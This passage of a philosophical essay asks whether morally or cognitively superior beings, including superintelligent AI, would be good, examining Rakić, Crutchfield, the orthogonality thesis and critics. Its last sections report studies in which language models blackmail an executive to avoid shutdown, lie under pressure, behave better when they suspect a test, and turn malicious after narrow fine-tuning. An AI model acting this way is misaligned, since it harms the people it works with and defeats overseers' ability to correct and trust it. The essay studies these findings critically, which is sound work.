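Rakić's other reason is gratitude. Post-persons would exist because we chose to create them, and they might infer that they had an extra duty to respect our rights. John Harris disagreed when he and Rakić discussed this. Rakić considers the objection that a woman conceived through rape need not feel indebted to her mother for existing. He answers that the mother never decided to bring her into existence, whereas we would be creating post-persons deliberately.

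Deliberately creating post-persons may not be enough to earn their gratitude. A couple might have a daughter because they want an unpaid farmhand, and she would owe them very little for that decision. Most of us would also have no part in the choice to create post-persons. If a laboratory with 200 employees made the first ones, their gratitude to those employees would not obviously protect the other eight billion people.

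### The syllogism

Rakić wants more than a probability, so he adds a deductive argument:

1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
2. Post-persons, as he defines them, are morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.

He infers that anyone who cares about morality should accept what post-persons judge to be morally preferable and act on it. Even a decision to annihilate us would be, he writes, "by necessity a morally superior stance" to our wish to go on existing. He also thinks that our duty to improve our moral judgements gives us a duty to create post-persons. He understands why people might refuse out of fear for themselves and their families, and suggests proceeding gradually, to give us or our descendants time to prepare or to become post-persons. But he suspects that if the danger is far in the future, our concern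 for the species may be only "species narcissism".

The conclusion follows only if "morally enhanced" means the same thing in both premises. In premise 2 it means having a stronger inclination to act on one's moral beliefs, which is how Rakić defines enhanced morality when he describes post-persons. In premise 1 it has to mean having better moral beliefs. Elsewhere Rakić says that moral enhancement includes a better understanding of morality, and he could add this to his definition of a post-person. But then a strong will would no longer be enough to make a being a post-person, and he would need a reason to think that the enhancement he recommends would also improve judgement.

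Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't follow that we have a duty to create post-persons. A duty to improve ourselves isn't met by creating better beings, just as a man doesn't improve his own driving by raising a daughter who drives well.

Rakić's argument is also in tension with his view of consent. He insists that moral enhancement must be voluntary, because forcing it on us would downgrade us as moral agents. Killing people against their will is presumably worse than morally enhancing them against their will, yet he would have us accept the killing if post-persons judged it best.

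### Huckleberry Finn and the sincere fanatic

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses how Huck, in Mark Twain's novel, does the right thing because he is too weak to do what he thinks he ought to. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels much better.

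As Huck sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick but still thinks he has to turn Jim in. Then two men looking for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

Bennett points out that all the arguments in Huck's mind favour handing Jim over, and only his feelings for his friend weigh against it. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks Huck has also come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, and so acts for a good moral reason without recognising it as one. On either reading, a treatment that made Huck always act on his moral judgement would have led him to return Jim to slavery.

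Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, did act on his judgement. He told SS generals that they should be proud that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and remained decent. Bennett thinks Himmler had a sincere but vile morality, and that he kept some ordinary human sympathy but overcame it. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to this conflict. If we judge people only by whether they do what they believe they ought to do, Himmler ranks above Huck.

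Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian, apparently felt no conflict between his moral judgements and his feelings. He argued that sinners deserved to burn for ever because a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and an offence against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He added that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight. Bennett admires Edwards's intellect but calls his morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards's powerful mind and the apparent agreement between his judgements and feelings did not correct his views about hell.

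The effect of closing the gap between judgement and action depends on how good the person's judgement is. If someone judges rightly in 80% of cases and acts on 60% of their judgements, whether right or wrong, they act on a right judgement in 48% of cases and on a wrong one in 12%. If they always acted on their judgement, the figures would be 80% and 20%, so the good and the harm they do would both grow by two-thirds. This would probably be an improvement for most people, whose views about everyday matters such as lying and stealing are decent enough. But if someone who judges wrongly in 80% of cases made the same change, the share of cases in which they act wrongly would rise from 48% to 80%.

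Rakić has since conceded that strengthening people's motivation to act morally can work only in a limited number of morally unambiguous cases. This restriction is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which cases are unambiguous, and that person could be mistaken, as Huck was when he thought his own case was clear.

Bennett's account does, however, give some support to the view that greater minds would be morally better. Bennett says Huck's basic trouble is that he can't or won't think abstractly. It never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, and that helping Jim is therefore not theft. Huck concludes that morality is useless and decides to do whatever is easiest. A more reflective boy might have revised his principles, which Bennett recommends doing by checking them against our sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, gave up the belief that it is sweet and fitting to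 die for one's country after watching men die in the First World War.

Sympathy isn't always right. A mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor even though her sympathy makes her want to hold on. But people who have both principles and sympathies can use each to find mistakes in the other. An enhancement that sharpened Huck's reasoning and left his affection for Jim alone might have improved his judgement, but one that strengthened his obedience to conscience would have overridden the sympathy that kept him from turning Jim in.

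### When a better judge says that we should die

Now suppose that post-persons really do have much better moral judgement than we do. They would still not be right every time. Imagine that, before consulting them, we think there is a 1% chance that annihilating humanity would be right, and that post-persons answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. In 10,000 cases we would expect the following results:

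| | Post-persons favour annihilation | Post-persons oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Annihilation is right (100 cases) | 95 | 5 |
| Annihilation is wrong (9,900 cases) | 495 | 9,405 |

They favour annihilation in 590 cases and are right in 95 of them, about 16%. So if they told us that humanity should die, they would probably be mistaken, even though they are excellent judges. Annihilation is so rarely right that their occasional errors in the 9,900 cases where it is wrong outnumber their correct verdicts in the 100 where it is right.

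Their verdict would still be strong evidence, raising the probability that annihilation is right from 1% to 16%. The same verdict from a person who is right 80% of the time would raise it only to about 4%. But post-persons would have to be right 99% of the time for their verdict to make annihilation as likely to be right as wrong, and about 99.95% of the time for us to be 95% sure that it was right. Agreement among them would help if they made their mistakes independently. Two judges who were each right 95% of the time would then bring the probability to about 78%. But post-persons made in the same laboratory might well make the same mistakes.

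Rakić could object that the 1% estimate comes from inferior judges. If we started from 50% instead, a verdict by post-persons in favour of annihilation would make it 95% likely to be right. But we also have to rely on our own judgement to decide that post-persons are 95% accurate and that we should defer to better judges at all. Few people are more confident of either claim than they are that killing everyone would be wrong.

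He may mean only that post-persons would reach their decision in a better way than we reach our wish to live. That could be true. But a careful jury can convict an innocent man, even though it considered the evidence more impartially than his wife, who just wants him home. She is still right that he shouldn't go to prison, and the jury's care doesn't oblige him to be pleased with the verdict.

### Post-persons as moral exemplars

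Crutchfield does not ask us to accept our own destruction. He thinks that creating post-persons would be in our interest. He calls them "moral post-persons", because moral enhancement would have raised them above us, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The best people we know put other people's interests before their own when the two conflict.
2. Moral post-persons would have whatever makes these people good, to a greater degree.
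3. So moral post-persons would put our interests before their own.
4. They would also be better than we are at preventing disasters such as climate change.
5. So we should create them.

He takes his account of the best people, whom he calls moral exemplars, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Exemplars are people whose character we still admire after close observation and reflection, and we most admire their concern for others when they have acquired it and not simply been born with it. One of her examples is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief in the Polish city of Lvov. In 1943 he found Jews hiding from the Nazis in the sewers. At first they paid him for his help, but he came to see saving them as his mission, and risked his life to bring them food, medicine and Sabbath candles.

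Agar argued that post-persons might be permitted to sacrifice us for their own benefit. Crutchfield answers that being permitted to do something doesn't mean you will do it. Socha could have taken the money and then collected a reward for betraying the people who had paid him. If post-persons were at least as good as Socha, they would give up opportunities to benefit at our expense.

This is a good answer if the post-persons would be acting for themselves. But an unselfish post-person could also sacrifice us for other post-persons. Many doctors who experiment on monkeys to find a treatment for Parkinson's disease are devoted to their patients, and greater devotion might make them work harder at the experiments. Socha put others before himself, but we can't tell from his example how a post-person as good as he was would choose between two groups of others.

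Crutchfield considers the related objection that post-persons might care only about beings of their own status. He replies that concern for others widens as status rises. Dogs look after the interests of few or no other beings, chimpanzees probably look after those of more, and some people devote their lives to animals. He concludes that post-persons wouldn't treat us as we treat chimpanzees. He may be right, but humans also have a greater capacity than chimpanzees to harm other species, and they run slaughterhouses as well as animal shelters.

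Crutchfield also answers a worry about how post-persons would become good. If we admire Socha partly because he acquired his concern for others, we might admire post-persons less, whose concern came from a treatment. Crutchfield replies that they would be no less useful to us, just as Barry Bonds hit more home runs than Hank Aaron even if we admire him less for using steroids.

### What evidence could count against this

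Crutchfield says that if post-persons turned out to be nothing like Socha, we would be wrong about who the exemplars are, and so probably wrong about what morality requires. He thinks this would make it even more important to create post-persons, because we would need them to correct us.

It is hard to see what post-persons could do that would count against his view. He would take their helping us as confirmation, and their locking us in laboratories as evidence only that we had badly misunderstood morality. He leaves out the obvious possibility that beings who locked us in laboratories are cleverer than we are but morally no better. He would reply that such beings aren't moral post-persons, but he would still need to explain how anyone could have told the difference beforehand.

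The reply also undermines his main argument. He began with our belief that Socha was good and inferred that post-persons would look after us. If we are wrong about Socha, we lose our reason to expect this. Post-persons might still improve our moral views, but creating them would no longer be the self-help strategy he set out to defend.

People sometimes find out that they were wrong about an exemplar. Zagzebski's other main example, which Crutchfield repeats, is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without learning disabilities live together. In 2020 L'Arche published an inquiry which found that Vanier had sexually abused several women. His admirers had not known what he did, but they had understood what goodness was. Once they knew, they condemned the abuse by the moral standards they already had, rather than changing those standards to fit him.

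We could treat post-persons the same way. Before enhancing anyone, researchers could write down what would count as failure, such as lying to gain power, breaking promises when no one is watching, or ignoring the suffering of people or animals who can't repay kindness. They could then enhance a few volunteers slightly and compare their conduct with other people's over several years. If the volunteers behaved worse, the researchers should stop. This would test Crutchfield's prediction fairly only if he dropped the reply that bad results would show how much we needed post-persons.

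Someone who meant to deceive the researchers could behave well until such a test was over, as Vanier did in public for decades. The test would also be a poor guide to beings much further above us than the volunteers.

### Two ways to define a post-person

Both authors face a dilemma over the meaning of "post-person". If it means a being of exceptional goodness, post-persons would be good by definition, but we would need evidence that enhancing someone's mental powers, or doing anything else to them, would produce such a being. If it means a being of exceptional mental capacity, we have some idea of how people might try to produce one, but we don't know whether it would be good. Defining post-persons by their moral status, as most of the debate does, leaves that question open too.

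Crutchfield's argument relies on both definitions of a post-person. He accepts Agar's argument that cognitive enhancement is likely to produce post-persons, in the sense of beings with superior mental powers. But when he predicts how post-persons would behave, he says that they would put others first, and adds, "That's what makes them moral post-persons!" Agar's argument gives no reason to think that beings with superior mental powers would put others first.

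Rakić is more careful. He says that creating post-persons is desirable if and only if they are morally as well as cognitively enhanced, and he doesn't claim that cognitive enhancement alone would improve them morally. The problem is that his syllogism requires their moral judgement to be good, but his definition requires only that they follow it.

A defender could try to connect capacity and goodness without relying on a definition. Persons are supposed to have their status because they can respond to reasons, including moral ones. A being with a far greater capacity to respond to reasons than ours might therefore notice moral reasons that we miss and be more strongly moved by them. This is the best reply available to either author, and a Kantian will find it attractive.

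The reply works only if the enhancement improves the right part of the capacity to respond to reasons. That capacity includes seeing that a stranger needs help, judging that one ought to help, and being moved to do it. EVR could describe sensible solutions to other people's problems but couldn't manage his own life, so a person can have some of these abilities without the others. If an enhancement improved all of them, we would expect better conduct, but its makers would have improved the being's judgement and motives as well as its intellect. The reply therefore gives us no reason to expect goodness from a being whose makers had improved only its mathematics or planning.

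Rakić could also say that his definition is a target rather than a prediction. Architects decided what they wanted from a fireproof building before anyone knew how to make one, without claiming that existing buildings met that standard. This is a reasonable way to use a definition, but it supports a more modest claim than either author makes, namely that people who set out to create greater minds should choose enhancements that improve judgement and motives as well as intelligence.

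In *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2014), Agar argues that biomedical methods would probably strengthen some of the things that contribute to moral judgement and not others. Ordinary judgement depends on a balance among these, so he expects unbalanced enhancement to cause mistakes. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* answers that being strong in one part of morality need not make a person's judgement worse overall. A nurse with unusual compassion and an ordinary sense of fairness may be better than most people at judging how to treat the dying, though she may also be worse than most at deciding which of two patients should get the last bed.

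So it would matter which motives people strengthened, and in what combination. They would have to choose with the moral judgement they have now, because the post-persons who might advise them wouldn't exist yet.

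## The same question asked of superintelligent machines

The post-persons that Agar and Rakić discuss might begin as humans and keep most of their human feelings. A superintelligent machine, which would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, might have none. If it behaved well without them, the cause would have to be its intelligence or the way people had built it.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

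Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that such machines could kill everyone, once expected them to be good. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would do what was right, and would understand it better than we could. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, sets out the argument he then gave for building one:

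1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is equally good, so we can leave this possibility out of our calculations.
3. If it has one, the problem of finding it is probably too hard for humans, but a superintelligence could solve it.
4. So we should build a superintelligence.

He also answered people who feared that a superintelligent machine would wipe us out. He argued that they had to mean either that wiping us out was right, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

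Yudkowsky later decided that he had confused "right" with "whatever would compel any mind to act". He had never argued that these were the same. If they aren't, step 2 leaves out the most dangerous possibility. If there were a 50% chance (an invented number) that some argument would compel every possible mind to behave well, there would also be a 50% chance that no argument would. In that case, a superintelligence would pursue whatever aims its programmers had given it, perhaps by accident, and people would still care very much whether it killed them.

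Yudkowsky began to see this in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw in his theory and tried to fix it by designing a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. To do that, he had to work out how to write a morality into a program, and over the following years he gave up his earlier view.

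### Hume, Kant and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the question in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). If machines could design more intelligent machines, and those could do the same, the result might be an "intelligence explosion". On Hume's view, the final machines could have any values, however intelligent they were. Kant thought a fully rational being would be fully moral, so on his view, if intelligence and rationality increase together, we could expect a morality explosion too.

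Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that Kant may have had in mind a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine might gain intelligence without gaining this rationality. If Kant is right, the people who build the machines would also find it harder to control later generations of them, which might reject their makers' values as irrational.

An essay from Oxford University Press (2015) argues that superintelligent machines could be dangerous even if Hume was wrong, and so rejects the view that it is prudent to plan as though he were right. Humans might expect to converge on values that favour humans, but a superintelligence that discovered the correct values might find that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside. Rakić would have us accept that verdict. Anyone who wouldn't has reason to worry about machines that are better than us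 at ethics as well as machines that are indifferent to it.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the Humean side its usual wording and its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It treats intelligence and final goals as independent axes, so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

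The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very stupid system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky has described the thesis as including the claim that moral internalism is false, in a list of statements to which Caplan (2016) replied. (Caplan, an economist, agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.) Bostrom thinks the thesis needs no such claim. Even if some beliefs can move an agent without help from a desire, he argues, the thesis could survive in several ways:

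- A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
- It might become extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs.
- Its design might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom also argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must be moved by them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full understanding requires. He makes the same point about Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he might still be excellent at getting what he wants.

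This defence works because Bostrom defines intelligence to exclude moral understanding. This is reasonable, since he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and skill at planning matters most for that. But we can't infer from this definition whether the systems people build will have moral understanding.

### What is possible and what is likely

The thesis is that a great many combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are equally likely. It could be true whether every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind or none did. Bostrom adds that giving a machine the goals we choose might be very difficult in practice.

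He thinks we can still make some predictions. If the designers are competent, the machine will have the goals they intended. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives and keep them as its intelligence grows, though copying or enhancement could corrupt them. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping the final goal unchanged, are useful for almost any final goal.

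The last of these makes it harder to hope that a machine would reform itself. If the sand counter foresaw that moral reflection would turn it into a benefactor of humanity, it would have a reason to avoid reflecting, because a benefactor would count less sand. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that already has the goal of becoming compassionate and would therefore have a reason to change.

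### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes these, along with goals so complicated that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

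Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would pursue whatever reward someone specified. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need to compute things that no computer can. But he imagines giving such an agent a goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal. If the thesis is false, there must be some goal for which even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive to succeed. This is hard to believe about a goal like counting sand.

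Another argument concerns "oracles", superintelligent systems that do nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine could ask the oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions, then choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with the same goal. So anyone who thinks that all superintelligences must be moral has to deny that anyone could build an oracle.

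They might deny this by arguing that a system clever enough to answer every question would also care how people used its answers. But a weather forecast is just as accurate for a smuggler as for a fisherman, and it is unclear how accurate a forecasting system would have to be before it cared who used its forecasts. If Persson and Savulescu's malicious few got hold of an oracle, they would be in the paperclip maker's position, because they could use a superior intellect without sharing any scruples it might have.

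Armstrong accepts that he has not proved the thesis for machines that people could build. His main practical conclusion is that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so designers have to work on the goals directly. When he introduced a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, he wrote that it would succeed if it forced people to argue for their view that a clever AI will work out the right morality, instead of assuming it.

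### Petersen on machines that have to learn their goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, does offer an argument. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what to want. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a great deal open. Does a clamp count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap at once? What if it could never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips? Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen argues that this could make it ethical, roughly as follows:

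1. A machine with a complex goal has to work out what the goal is by making its beliefs and aims fit together.
2. To make coherent plans, it has to cooperate with its own future selves.
3. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project.
4. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, so the machine will see its designers' intentions as part of its own project.
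5. Its designers' goals are bound up with other people's, so it will end up looking for aims that fit with everyone's.
6. Looking for such aims is what ethical reasoning consists of, or very nearly.

Petersen uses the argument to answer a puzzle about how anyone can learn a final goal. If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard looks like its real goal, but without a standard the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the correction without being a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, for example, we think he has learned something.

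Steps 4 and 5 are the weakest. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist. Petersen could answer that the daughter has other wishes, whereas his machine is still finding out what it wants. But then its designers would have to build it to treat their intentions as evidence about its goal. Coherence also doesn't determine how much weight each person's aims should get, since Ben was consistent in counting a stranger's good at half the value of his own.

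Petersen admits that a thoroughly coherent Caligula seems possible, and that his argument doesn't cover machines with a simple goal that someone could specify precisely, such as copying one exact paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is roughly what one would expect from an argument with several plausible steps, since five independent steps that are each 80% likely have about a 33% chance of all being true. He agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

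### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis in the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI may well arrive and escape our control, and that it could have any goal. They think the two premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would escape our control because it had more of the general intelligence that humans have. But it could have any goal only if its intelligence were purely instrumental, meaning that it looks for ways to reach its goal without evaluating whether the goal is good. Humans do evaluate their goals, and sometimes change them as a result. A machine with more general intelligence than humans should be able to do the same.

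Müller and Cannon imagine a far more capable version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. According to people who fear such a machine, it could work out that it would lose if someone switched it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Yet their view seems to imply that it couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think about so much beyond the game but not about this.

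The best reply is that the machine could have this thought and not act on it. To bribe people successfully, it would need to understand that they care about honour and promises, and it could know every argument against bribery. But understanding that people care about these things wouldn't make the machine care about them. It might even examine its own goal, but it would have to judge that goal by some standard, and if it valued only winning at Go, the goal would meet that standard. Humans usually revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, as Huck's conscience conflicted with his affection for Jim.

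Müller and Cannon consider whether there could be moral insight without moral motivation, and doubt that this would save the argument. They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to win at Go. It would lack only the motive we would want it to have, and the orthogonality thesis allows for such a machine.

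Still, their paper shows that the thesis alone can't support a prediction of disaster. If a general intelligence had many values, some of them decent, reflection might improve its goals as it does ours. They also point out that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Stronger claims without virtue

People might owe a machine a great deal even if it never became morally good. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss minds that run on computers and have interests. They call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does, and a "super-patient" if it has a higher moral status than ours.

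A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it is cheap to run, enjoys things more intensely, or runs much faster than a brain. If a mind ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, it would live through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year, and cutting its power for a day would deprive it of nearly three years of experience. It could also copy itself in minutes, so a small group could soon become an enormous population. None of these traits makes a mind honest or kind. A thief has the same right to life as a saint, and a selfish digital mind might have a stronger claim on electricity than either of them because it is fast and happy.

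Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, and don't conclude that humans should give up everything. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving these digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, if the digital minds made the world vastly richer. The proposal depends on the digital minds keeping to it, and their stronger moral claims give us no reason to expect that they would.

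### What current systems can tell us about judgement

Researchers can't establish what a superintelligence would do by studying existing AI systems, but they can now compare the moral opinions language models give when asked with what the same models do when given a task.

Models do well when people rate their moral advice. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had 900 Americans rate his advice and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, people found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, who, as McGrath would point out, had only their own moral views to check it against. Fluent, sympathetic prose may also have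 raised the model's ratings.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that know more are also more honest. The researchers first asked a model neutral questions and treated its consistent answer as its belief. They then gave it a reason to answer differently. In one example, it played a public relations assistant for the Fyre Festival, a notorious fraud, and was asked whether the organisers had cheated their customers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's earlier one. A model could therefore be honest or dishonest whether or not its beliefs were true.

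Across 30 models, the larger ones had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. None gave an openly honest answer in even half the cases. Some of the other answers may have come from following instructions, which often gave the model a role to play, and a human press officer might have done the same. But that only explains why greater knowledge did not make the models more honest, since they used it in whatever role they were given. *Safetywashing* (Ren and others, 2024), an earlier paper, similarly found that models with more general ability scored higher on tests of moral judgement but were not reliably better at avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games.

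### Objecting to blackmail and attempting it

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at an invented company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling the models not to use personal information in this way made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

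Many models work through a problem in writing before they act. In several runs, the model wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat anyway. This resembles weakness of will, but there are two other possible explanations. In some of these runs, the model also argued that the danger of a shutdown justified the blackmail, which would be bad judgement rather than a failure to act on good judgement. The written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what produced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

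The situation was also contrived, because the researchers left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

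This makes the more encouraging results hard to interpret. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable than its predecessors at many tasks and behaved considerably better in the company's tests of deception and similar misconduct. But its output also fairly often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model behaved somewhat worse, though generally no worse than earlier models, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

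Developers also want models to do only what their users have authorised. Going beyond that would be a serious fault in a powerful system, but staying within one's authority isn't the same as acting morally. A clerk can exceed his authority by leaking files to expose a crime, or stay within it while drafting eviction notices for families who have paid their rent. We would need to know what a model did and what it was trying to achieve before we could say that it had behaved immorally by exceeding its authority.

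### Training, and whether there is any judgement at all

Developers train models to behave in certain ways, so comparing older and newer models can't isolate the effect of intelligence. If a more capable model is more honest, the reason may be that its developers put more effort into training it to be honest.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. A small amount of extra training had made the model's apparent values much worse without reducing its intelligence in any way that would explain the change. This fits the orthogonality thesis, though only at GPT-4o's level of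 ability.

A defender of the claim that greater minds would be morally better could reply that none of these models reflects on its values as a person can, and that a much more capable one might. These experiments don't rule that out. They do show that systems can produce moral advice that people admire, and can state an accurate moral objection to something they are about to do.

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether language models make judgements or have motives at all. Some think the models only reproduce patterns from human writing, in which case a model that condemns blackmail isn't making a moral judgement. Others think that a system which uses moral reasons consistently across new cases has something close enough to judgement. The executive in Anthropic's scenario would have been blackmailed either way, but if the models don't judge, their blackmail isn't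 evidence about whether better judgement brings better motives.
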